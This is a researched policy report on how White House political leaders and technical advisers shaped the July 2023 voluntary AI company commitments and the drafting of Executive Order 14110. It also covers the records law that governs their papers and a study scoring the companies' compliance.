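# White House staff in the 2023 voluntary AI commitments and Executive Order 14110

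## The offices, the people and the evidence

In 2023 the White House under President Joe Biden tried twice to steer the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). On 21 July, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust. On 30 October, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest AI models to report to the government. Several offices worked on both, and in them politicians and their aides worked alongside people hired for their knowledge of AI. Observers still disagree about which group shaped the result, and most of the papers that could settle the question remain closed to the public.

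OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. The commitments followed on 21 July and the order on 30 October. In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, which the order had called for. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office.

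### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, mostly to the departments and agencies that work for him. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that the authority is nonetheless considered an inherent part of the presidency. According to the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, a valid order has the force of law unless Congress, a president or a court voids or revokes it.

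An executive order's reach depends on the legal authority behind it. As head of the executive branch, Biden could tell the Commerce Department to write guidance. He needed a statute to make private companies hand over information, so he used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defence. An executive order cannot appropriate money or give the president a power over companies that Congress has withheld.

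An act of Congress is harder to secure than an executive order because both chambers have to pass it, but a new president cannot repeal it with a signature. Executive Order 14110 was revoked that way after just under fifteen months. A voluntary promise is weaker than either a law or an order. A company that dropped one of the 2023 commitments might have harmed its reputation, but the commitments carried no penalty of their own.

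Executive orders usually follow a process that President Kennedy established. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sends the draft to the agencies it affects and collects their comments and proposed wording. The Attorney General and the Office of the Federal Register then review the result, and the president signs it. When an order follows this process, officials in several departments have a chance to change the text before the president sees it.

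### The offices

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology. It is small and cannot give orders to departments, so its influence depends on expertise and access to the president. In October 2022 it published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement of principles.

The staff of the National Security Council (NSC) coordinates security policy for the president across the military, diplomatic and intelligence agencies. Some of them were working on AI well before ChatGPT. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, former White House adviser Ben Buchanan described a small group who arrived in 2021 convinced that computing power would determine the course of AI. They spent two years getting limits on chip exports to China in place.

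The chief of staff's office controls much of what reaches the president's desk and presses departments for results. Buchanan, who later worked with that office, said the government moved much faster on things the chief of staff cared about (*International AI Policy*, 2024, the transcript of an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank). The vice president's office has little formal power over departments, but it can bring people together and represent the country abroad, and Harris did both on AI.

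The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prepares the president's budget, coordinates the drafting of executive orders and instructs agencies on how to manage themselves, including how to use AI. The Commerce Department, which is outside the White House, did much of the work that Executive Order 14110 required. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology writes technical standards, and its Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls.

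### The people

In this report, a technical adviser is someone the government consults or employs for their knowledge of the technology. Political leadership means the president, the vice president and the senior aides who decide on their behalf.

| Person | Post | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Kamala Harris | Vice president | Political leadership |
| Jeff Zients | White House chief of staff | Political leadership |
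| Bruce Reed | Deputy chief of staff | Political leadership |
| Jake Sullivan | National security adviser, head of the NSC staff | Political leadership |
| Gina Raimondo | Secretary of commerce | Political head of a department, outside the White House |
| Arati Prabhakar | Director of OSTP and the president's science adviser | Between the two |
| Ben Buchanan | Special adviser on AI, earlier on the NSC staff | Technical adviser who gained authority |

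Prabhakar is a physicist who had run DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and her office exists to give technical advice. She also sat in Biden's Cabinet, so she both advised on the technology and helped lead the administration.

Buchanan is harder to classify. He came to government from a professorship at Georgetown University, and the White House employed him for his expertise. But he told ChinaTalk that he had more control once he moved to the chief of staff's office and the domestic side. An expert backed by the chief of staff can settle questions that an expert on the NSC staff can only argue about. Some of what Buchanan did depended on that political authority, so counting all of it as technical advice would overstate what expertise achieved by itself.

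The public evidence also ties him more closely to the drafting than anyone else. Asked in December 2024 about the Blueprint, the order and the 2024 memorandum, he told CSIS that the administration's AI policy "was written by the same people". He credited Alondra Nelson and the team at OSTP with the Blueprint, but named no one for the order in that answer. He named Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins to ChinaTalk as the 2021 group of colleagues behind the chip controls, but that does not establish what any of them wrote in 2023.

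### Five stages of influence

It helps to separate five kinds of work on a policy: raising an issue, proposing a measure, writing the text, deciding, and carrying it out. One person may do several of these, but often different people do each. Someone who then asks only "who wrote it?" will identify whoever wrote the text and credit them with the whole policy.

The chip controls of October 2022 show how much that question can miss. By Buchanan's account to ChinaTalk, he and others worked out the theory in print in 2019 and 2020, then raised the issue inside the White House in 2021, when Covid, Afghanistan and then Ukraine took up most of the attention. Sullivan and other senior staff heard them out, departments argued over the proposal, and the administration acted the following year. Buchanan wanted the most aggressive version, but Sullivan had to weigh concerns that Buchanan, as his adviser,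 could ignore, and the final controls were milder. In one meeting a colleague told "Professor Buchanan" that he had worked out the theory but that they were now dealing with practice. Enforcement then fell to the Commerce Department. A list of drafters would not show that the experts dominated the work of developing the theory and raising the issue, but not enforcement.

Authorship is a poor guide for another reason. At the CSIS event, the host passed on a panellist's complaint that the order and the 2024 memorandum read like the work of two different administrations. Buchanan thought the documents were consistent and said the same people had written them. If the panellist was right about the contrast and Buchanan was right about who wrote the documents, the drafters' own views cannot explain the difference. One would have to look at what their superiors had asked for, or at which departments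 had to agree.

Raising an issue is also different from proposing a measure. A president who worries about faked voices has put that subject on the agenda, but this does not mean he chose a technique for marking synthetic audio. Somebody else may have had to tell him that one existed.

### How far to trust the accounts

Participants speaking on the record supply much of what the public knows. They were present and are named, so a plain falsehood could hurt them, but they also have reputations to build. The Associated Press article *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), published on the day of the signing, included recollections from Zients and Reed. Zients remembered Biden insisting that a normal government pace would not do. Reed described a president both impressed and alarmed, who had seen fake images of himself and his dog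 and who found more to worry about in a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI villain. These recollections make Biden look engaged, which is how two of his closest aides would want him to look that morning, and no outsider can check a private remark at Camp David. The length of the last review of the order, on 26 October, is better evidence of his attention. It ran for 70 minutes instead of the planned 30, and several aides were there who could contradict a false figure. But the meeting's length does not show whether the president changed the text.

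Buchanan's interviews need similar care. In December 2024 he was a serving official with 42 days left, defending his employer's record. By late 2025 he could speak more openly, but he had begun advising AI companies, including Anthropic, one of the seven that made the commitments. He disclosed this himself to ChinaTalk. His statements against his own interest deserve the most weight. He claimed no credit for the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and he conceded that he would have set some technical limits in the chip controls differently. His judgement that facts mostly beat lobbying in the fights he took part in deserves less weight, since he was on the winning side.

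Readers can easily confuse an authorized anonymous briefing with a leak, in which the source is hiding from the boss. The official who briefed reporters on the Sunday before the signing was anonymous because the White House required it, as Boak and O'Brien noted, and was delivering the administration's message with nobody's reputation at stake. Such a briefing is good enough for claims that anyone can later check against the text, such as the deadlines of 90 to 365 days that the official described. It is close to worthless as evidence of whose idea something was unless a second source agrees.

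Matching passages are useful evidence because they do not depend on memory. If an unusual number or definition appears in a think tank's paper and then in the order months later, the drafters may well have taken it from the paper. But both groups may have taken it from a third source, or the think tank may have heard it from the drafters. A shared phrase such as "red-teaming" (testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm) is almost no evidence of borrowing, since everyone in the field used it. A match is also weak evidence of who decided to adopt the wording.

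Released documents would be better evidence than any of these. Successive drafts with tracked changes, agency comments and decision memos to the president could show who added or removed a sentence. Few such papers on the order are public, largely for legal reasons.

### When the files open

Until the 1970s, presidents owned their papers. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 made them public property and set a timetable for opening them. The public has no right to see the records for the first five years after a presidency, but anyone may then request them under the Freedom of Information Act, the general law on access to government documents (Stuessy 2023, *The Presidential Records Act*). Requests for Biden's and Harris's records can begin on 20 January 2030, according to the Biden Presidential Library's *Frequently Asked Questions*, though the library may open some of them sooner.

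An outgoing president can close six categories of record for up to twelve years, which for Biden means until January 2037. Three of them could cover the papers that matter most for the commitments and the order: classified material on defence or foreign policy, trade secrets and commercial information, and confidential advice between the president and his advisers or among the advisers. The last category includes almost any memo in which a member of staff proposed a measure. Stuessy notes that archivists cannot use the general exemption for internal deliberation to withhold a former president's records. Advice therefore loses its main protection when the twelve years end.

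The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) notes that former and sitting presidents can still claim a constitutional privilege after either period ends. A queue of requests can also delay access. CBS News reported that a request to the George W. Bush library might take twelve years to answer.

The Act covers the chief of staff, the vice president and the NSC staff, who create presidential records. OSTP, OMB and the Commerce Department create federal records, which people can request without waiting for 2030. Agencies may refuse to release their internal deliberations, so early requests may not produce drafts. Still, records from the science office and the departments will probably become available some years before those of the people who made the decisions. A historian working in 2028 could easily overrate the importance of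 the technical side for that reason alone.

Congressional committees, courts and the sitting president can get Biden's files earlier under a special provision of the Presidential Records Act. But on 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) declared the Act unconstitutional, arguing that Congress has no power to regulate a president's papers. A federal judge disagreed on 20 May and ordered the Trump White House to follow the Act. CREW's *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026) describes the case from the perspective of the watchdog groups that brought it. The government appealed, and at the hearing on 16 October the judges pressed its lawyer hard, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. No ruling had been reported by early December. The National Archives has held Biden's files since January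 2025, but if the government wins, the public might not have the right to request them in 2030.

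## The company commitments of July 2023

The White House announced the commitments eleven weeks after Vice President Harris met with four AI chief executives. The drafts are still not public, so the main evidence about the negotiations is a few interviews, press reports from the time and the wording of the final text.

### From May to July

On 4 May 2023 Harris met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The White House (2023) named nine other officials in its readout: Zients, Reed, Sullivan, Raimondo, Prabhakar, Biden's advisers on domestic policy and the economy, the White House counsel and senior adviser Mike Donilon. Only Prabhakar held a technical post. Biden dropped in to tell the executives that they had to make sure their products were safe before releasing them.

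The discussion covered how open the companies should be about their systems, how to evaluate those systems, and how to secure them against attack. In July the companies made promises on all three subjects. They also made a promise about marking AI-generated images and sound, a subject that does not appear in the readout. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* (2023), Anne Neuberger, one of Sullivan's deputies, had met companies in April and pushed for watermarking.

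According to the readout, the executives promised only to keep talking. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a magazine profile of Reed from the week of the signing, for which he gave two interviews, reports that the negotiation started when officials told the companies to come back in a month with ideas for the rules that should govern their industry. It says Reed's office then worked with the companies and "cobbled together a document" of what they might accept.

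Buchanan gave a slightly different account on the Washington AI Network podcast (2024). He said that Biden and Harris had brought the executives in to discuss the need for voluntary commitments, and that the White House had then worked on these with the companies. His account gives the White House more credit, since it already knew what kind of promise it wanted, whereas in the profile it assembled ideas that the companies were expected to supply. Both accounts may be partly right, because an official can ask for commitments and let the companies suggest what they should contain.

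KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* described Reed as managing the AI policy process. He said in an interview that the White House had pushed for speed because the technology was moving so fast. Buchanan became special adviser on AI in June, after the talks had begun. None of these accounts names the officials who dealt with each company.

Others also gave their views in the meantime, though it is hard to tell what difference they made. At the companies' request, the White House held a second meeting, on cybersecurity. Biden met researchers in San Francisco on 20 June, and in July Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders. Former president Barack Obama was also in touch with the companies. In its fact sheet of 21 July, available in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration listed twenty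 governments it had consulted on the commitments, including Britain, Japan, India, Kenya and Brazil.

By then Amazon, Meta and Inflection had joined the original four companies. *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023) lists the executives who came to the White House for the announcement. Amodei was the only chief executive from the May meeting who returned. OpenAI and Microsoft sent their presidents, Greg Brockman and Brad Smith, and Google sent its head of global affairs.

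### What the companies promised

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a three-page White House document, contains the full text of the eight numbered commitments, grouped under the headings of safety, security and trust.

The two safety commitments cover testing and information sharing. In the first, companies promised internal and external red-teaming, with "significant attention" to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; tool use, including control of physical systems; models' ability to copy themselves; and societal risks such as bias. External red-teaming means "drawing on independent domain experts", so a company could comply by hiring consultants of its choice. In the second, companies promised to "work toward" sharing information about dangers with other companies and governments, and to establish or join a forum for developing common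 safety standards.

Under security, companies promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The companies agreed to limit access to staff who need it, run a programme to detect insider threats and store the weights securely. The fourth commitment was to reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses, either through new bounties or by adding AI systems to an existing scheme.

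Four of the commitments came under the heading of trust. The companies agreed to develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated sound and images. They would publish reports on significant new models, covering capabilities, limitations, societal risks and safety tests, but would include dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". They would also prioritize research on societal risks and build advanced AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change. Building such AI is hard to count as a concession, because the companies hoped to sell it.

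White House officials admitted to reporters that some companies were already doing some of what they had committed to. A New York Times report, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, called the rules "largely the lowest common denominator" and cited experts who saw them as existing practice. KTVZ identified one change. Most of the seven companies already did red-teaming internally, but now, for the first time, all seven had committed to letting outside experts test their systems before release.

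No participant in these accounts named a promise that a company had refused, but gaps in the text suggest where agreement was difficult. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the text has no rule on when a company may deliberately publish a model's weights. Meta gave away the weights of some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were more cautious, so a common rule would have required at least one company to change its practice. Ee and O'Brien also noted that the text does not say how test results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could find a serious danger, report it and release the model anyway without violating the commitment as written.

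In places, the administration also promised more in its fact sheet than the companies did. It wrote of letting users know "when content is AI generated", but the commitment covers only audio and visual material, not text. Watermarking text is technically difficult, and Ee and O'Brien could not tell whether that or politics explained the omission. The commitment also exempts content that people can easily recognise as artificial, "such as the default voices of AI assistants". This exemption is so narrow that it looks as if a company requested it to protect its voice assistant, though no document confirms this.

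### The models that counted

A clause before the eight commitments limits those that mention particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of that frontier are OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

The scope clause limited the five most concrete commitments, which cover red-teaming, protection of model weights, bounties, watermarking and public reports. Each refers to models or systems "within scope" or "in scope". The three vaguer commitments, to share information, study societal risks and help with great challenges, do not depend on the clause in the same way.

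The five commitments therefore applied to no model on the market on the day of the announcement. Tim Fist of the think tank CNAS (2023) noted that they would also not cover any new system that was only as capable as GPT-4. Davis Wright Tremaine read the commitments similarly, telling clients in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that they concerned the next generation of models.

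There was a case for limiting the promise to models more powerful than the current ones. Testing takes time and money, and a model stronger than all earlier ones is the most likely to have dangers nobody has seen before. Companies had already released GPT-4 and its rivals, so a promise to test those before release would have come too late. But the clause is badly drafted. It contains no measure of power, so each company could judge for itself whether its new model was "overall" stronger. It is also unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the day of each release. If it means July 2023, the clause would soon cover almost every important model. If it means the day of release, a company whose models were always slightly behind the leader's would never have to do anything. The October order avoided this problem by using training compute, which a company can calculate.

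Anthropic had released Claude 2, one of the examples, only on 11 July. Either somebody revised the clause in the ten days before the announcement, or Anthropic had told the drafters about the model in advance.

### Why the companies agreed

No statute let the White House demand these commitments. Zients nevertheless promised to use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce them, and said legislation was also necessary, according to NPR's report *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (Michigan Public, 2023). In Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023), he said Biden would ask Congress for more power and resources, which was an admission that the government's existing powers were not enough.

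The commitments had some value. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise about safety might count as deception. The government also buys a great deal of software. The administration's fact sheet announced that OMB would soon publish draft guidance on how agencies buy and use AI, and three of the seven signatories were among the country's largest cloud providers.

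The prospect of an executive order added some pressure. The fact sheet confirmed that one was coming, and a company that had just refused to cooperate could expect officials to listen to it less while they wrote the order. Reed had seen similar pressure work before. In 2018, as an adviser to the children's media group Common Sense Media, he helped California legislators negotiate a privacy law while a property developer was paying for a stricter ballot initiative. Technology companies disliked the law but found it acceptable given the alternative. An executive order was a smaller threat than a ballot initiative, though, because it could not go beyond existing law.

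The companies' own interest probably explains more. According to The New York Times, the commitments were a way for them to forestall or shape legislation and to show that they were taking the technology seriously. They wanted to keep their model weights secret in any case. Nick Clegg of Meta hoped that the commitments would become a model for other governments, at a time when the European Union was close to adopting much stricter rules. Ee and O'Brien suggested that the commitments might also reduce the antitrust risk of sharing information with competitors, because the White House had now told the companies to share information about safety. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for that purpose. They can hardly have designed it in five days, so at least one of the commitments covered something they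 were already planning.

Smaller competitors had reason to worry. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, told NPR that established firms like such arrangements because they expect the rules to suit them. The Associated Press reported a similar concern in Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023), that rich early movers could afford to comply with regulation and newcomers could not. The commitments themselves cost companies little, so publicity was enough to obtain them. In return for modest promises, each company got its executive photographed beside the president as a responsible developer.

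### More signatures and the G7 code

On 12 September 2023, eight more companies signed the commitments: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Raimondo and Zients hosted them, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed them in July 2024.

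The eight new signatories received a revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). The biggest difference from the July version is in the scope clause. The commitments now applied to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment", so each company took on some obligation. Under the July wording, a company whose best model was weaker than GPT-4 could have signed without committing to any testing, and several of the eight were in that position or barely built large models.

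Most of the other edits favoured the companies. Red-teaming and information sharing now had to be consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". Companies had to attend to the five risk areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The preamble now included a statement that different companies have different responsibilities. IBM and Salesforce sell to other businesses and handle their customers' data under contract, so the reference to contractual obligations would have suited them. It is unknown whether either company asked for it.

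The commitments also influenced policy abroad. In July the administration said they supported Japan's work in the G7, the group of seven large democracies. On 30 October, the day Biden signed the order, the G7 published its own code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code has eleven points and, like the commitments, is voluntary. Buchanan told CSIS that it was "built heavily upon the voluntary commitments our companies made to us". He presented this as a good thing, because American industry had supplied the substance and diplomats had turned it into an international agreement. It also means that wording negotiated with seven companies in one summer became a reference point for governments whose citizens had no part in the talks.

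### Whether the companies kept their word

The most thorough assessment of whether companies kept the commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, used the commitments' own words to divide the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company ran an insider-threat programme or reported its model's limitations. They applied each question to 16 companies, which made 480 judgements. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

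A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. Press reports and leaks did not count. The researchers collected evidence up to the end of 2024. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, though Inflection, one of the seven July signatories, scored only 37%.

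| Commitment | Questions | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% | 10 |
| Rewards for outside reports | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |

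Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract but 23% in their detailed results, entirely because Palantir gets no points in one place and full marks in the other. The public record is also least informative on this commitment, since publishing detailed security arrangements would help thieves. The researchers acknowledge this, but each of the three questions was met by at least one company, so some disclosure was evidently possible.

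The poor result for rewards is harder to excuse, because a bounty works only if outsiders know about it, and half of the companies showed no evidence of one. On red-teaming, only OpenAI and Anthropic could document tests in every area the text lists, and six companies had no public evidence of the promised testing. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

The 92% average for marking AI-generated content overstates the companies' performance, because those that made no audio or image models received the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment. All 16 companies also scored for joining a forum on safety standards, because they belonged to a consortium that the Commerce Department's standards institute had set up. That point was easy to earn, but only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for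 sharing non-public information with the government.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public proof that a company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish much. The scoring could also be generous. Meta received credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms hides some abuse from detection. The totals also depend on how the researchers divided the text into questions. Seven of the 30 questions cover public reporting and only two cover rewards, so a company that wrote good reports could score well overall without offering a bounty.

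A bigger difficulty is that nobody scored the companies before July 2023. OpenAI's 83% could reflect the commitments, its earlier habits, or what customers and employees wanted. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories did better because the promises suited the way they already worked. If so, the White House had chosen companies that needed little persuading, and the high scores are poor evidence that it changed their conduct. MIT Technology Review did an earlier check on the first anniversary, relying on the companies' own replies, and found much the same pattern, with more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information.

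### A bridge to the order

Critics had predicted most of this on the first day. The Associated Press noted that the companies had agreed to outside oversight but that no one had specified who would audit them. Paul Barrett of New York University warned that the commitments were unenforceable and that Congress had to legislate. James Steyer, who founded Common Sense Media and had once employed Reed there, said that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" after making such pledges. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR that companies with money at stake should be part of the conversation but should not lead it.

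The White House did not really dispute that the commitments were weak. Its own text described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Reed called them "a bridge to where we need to go", and officials told his profiler that they were what had been possible in a month. Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, conceded that it was easy to find them "too weak, too vague, and too late", but still thought them important given how little Congress had passed.

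Buchanan made the strongest case for a link between the commitments and the order when he told the Washington AI Network that the order had built on the commitments. Companies had promised to test their models and publish reports, and the order then used the Defense Production Act to make them give the government much more detailed results. The link is real but partial, because the order imposed no comparable duty for bounties or research on societal risks. Officials were also already writing the order when the companies signed, so the commitments did not produce it. They did give the drafters a set of tests and safeguards that the leading companies had publicly accepted, so an objection to reporting on them would have sounded odd.

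The companies had agreed to keep their commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Wang and colleagues note that Trump left the commitments in place when he revoked the order in January 2025. The order was supposed to improve on the commitments, and there was still no one to check whether the companies were keeping them.

Trump's White House also turned to voluntary commitments. According to *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December,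 and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. All of them except SpaceX had signed the 2023 commitments, which most obviously lacked deadlines and auditors. But the companies will hire the auditors themselves, and the new promises, like those of 2023, are not legally binding.

### Who did what

Reed was worried about AI before the May meeting, partly because of outside experts. That spring he met Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and two colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, who told him that AI would soon exploit holes in computer code and copy a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed said their meeting hardened his views. But he was already inclined to listen when he invited them. He had helped to set up the centre in 2018, and Biden and Zients had already put him in charge of AI strategy.

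The individual measures came from several sources. Buchanan traced the idea of transparency reports to civil society. Neuberger, on the NSC staff, pressed for watermarking. The companies also contributed material they brought back after May, but nobody has published it, so their share could be anything from a few suggestions to most of the list.

Reed's office wrote the text with the companies. Someone who knew the field wrote the passages on self-replication and insider threats, but both sides employed such people, so the vocabulary is not enough to establish which side wrote them.

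Political leaders chose to seek promises from the companies instead of waiting for a law, set the pace and approved the announcement. Each company then decided whether to sign, which gave it a veto over its own obligations that no White House adviser had. The companies' own staff were solely responsible for carrying out the promises.

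## How the October order was drafted

The White House began preparing an executive order while the seven companies were still negotiating their commitments. The chief of staff's office ran both efforts, but the order was far bigger. *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, lists 150 tasks in the order for departments and other federal bodies. The evidence of how staff drafted it comes from press reports from the time, interviews with staff and officials' praise for colleagues moving to new jobs.

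### The ChatGPT demonstration

Biden watched a demonstration of ChatGPT in the Oval Office in early April 2023, according to Diamond's CNN report from that June, *From ChatGPT to executive orders*. An aide asked it to summarise a Supreme Court ruling, New Jersey v. Delaware, and turn it into a Bruce Springsteen song. A few weeks earlier, Biden had joked with Springsteen that the case, about rights to the Delaware River, gave Biden's home state of Delaware a claim to the singer. Zients, Reed and Prabhakar were in the room. The meeting also covered cybersecurity and jobs, and Biden reminded his aides that AI should be a top priority. Landers and Barr (2023) write in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, an ABC News report, that Biden also saw faked pictures and videos of himself.

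Levy (2024) writes in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, a WIRED profile, that Prabhakar carried a laptop into the Oval Office in March and that the president issued his order six months later. April is the better date, because Diamond was writing about ten weeks after the session and ABC's official also gave April, whereas the profile appeared more than a year later. The six-month interval doesn't fit a March session either, since the order came at the end of October. Prabhakar may, however, have given more than one demonstration.

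The profile probably also gives the session too much credit. By Diamond's account, the West Wing had considered AI a priority for weeks, and Levy notes that Prabhakar had been teaching senior officials about it. Specialists had been raising the subject for much longer, with less success. Several people who had advised the White House told Diamond that, despite OSTP's Blueprint of October 2022, they had worried that the administration was paying too little attention to AI policy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had left OSTP that summer, thought ChatGPT had spread a concern already held by people in the field to the general public. Prabhakar's advantage was that she could show the president the software, and she kept talking to him about it afterwards. In Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be coming ‘fast’* (2023), she described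 several conversations in which Biden first wanted to understand what the technology was and how people used it, then turned immediately to its consequences.

### From the first meetings to San Francisco

Senior officials began meeting two or three times a week that spring, with Zients's office in charge, and AI became a regular subject at the Saturday strategy sessions of Biden's closest advisers. One official told Diamond that Zients, who had become chief of staff in February, was an "accelerator" of the work. An early job was to list the existing federal regulations that could apply to AI and look for gaps. Sullivan's staff worked on cybersecurity and on international norms with the G7.

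On 20 June Biden met eight outside experts at the Fairmont hotel in San Francisco, MeriTalk reported. *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has ‘enormous promise’* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) counted some of them among Big Tech's loudest critics. The guests included James Steyer of Common Sense Media, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Biden told them he had "a lot to learn" and then asked the press to leave (Biden, *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). According to Boak and O'Brien, he told the advocates to take as long as they needed.

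Reed, who already had ties to Steyer's and Tristan Harris's groups, may have influenced the guest list. He was with the president that day, according to a press pool report kept by The American Presidency Project (2023). Biden saw critics on the trip, but a day earlier he had also attended two fundraisers, one of them co-hosted by Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI who sat on Microsoft's board.

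Nobody has connected a provision of the order to anything said at the Fairmont. Officials were already at work by then, and the White House described the trip as part of a process to develop "decisive actions" over the coming weeks. Diamond gives the meeting a more modest purpose, which was to let Biden hear from people outside the industry after he had dropped in on the chief executives in May. Biden kept asking questions through the summer and autumn. Boak and O'Brien report that AI came up at two meetings of his science advisory council and two Cabinet meetings, and that scientists showed him how it could model extreme weather.

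In June officials told Diamond to expect more than one executive order over the summer, but Biden signed just one, at the end of October. That timing does not fit well with Zients's recollection that the president refused to accept a "normal government pace". In the ABC report, Zients said that Biden had directed his team to move fast, while an unnamed official said Biden had told his advisers to take the time they needed. The official's account fits the timing better. Elizabeth Kelly, who worked on the order at the White House, told the Barefoot Innovation Podcast (2024) that they had done it quickly "for government at least", which seems about right.

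### Who wrote which parts

Reed led the government-wide effort behind both the commitments and the order, according to *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*, Common Sense Media's announcement that it was rehiring him. Of the staff below him, Buchanan and Kelly have the best-documented roles in the drafting. Kelly was then a special assistant to the president at the National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates economic policy.

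Kelly is a lawyer who worked on consumer finance under Obama and then helped build a financial technology company, which she and her colleagues sold to Capital One. She was not an AI researcher and lacked the authority of Zients or Reed, but she knew regulation and markets. Much of the order dealt with subjects like hers, where the difficult part was knowing what a federal agency could lawfully do.

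The most specific account of Kelly's role is in a February 2024 press release, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. It credits her with driving the order's "domestic components", which it lists as competition, privacy, and support for workers and consumers. In the same release, Reed called her a driving force behind the whole order. An official told TIME that she had been involved from the beginning, and NIST's *TIME Recognizes Elizabeth Kelly as one of the 100 most influential people* (2024) describes her as one of the lead drafters. This is a clearer statement that she helped write the order than Buchanan's remark that "the same people" wrote the administration's AI policies. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, Kelly began to call herself "the" driving force, then corrected this to "one of the driving forces".

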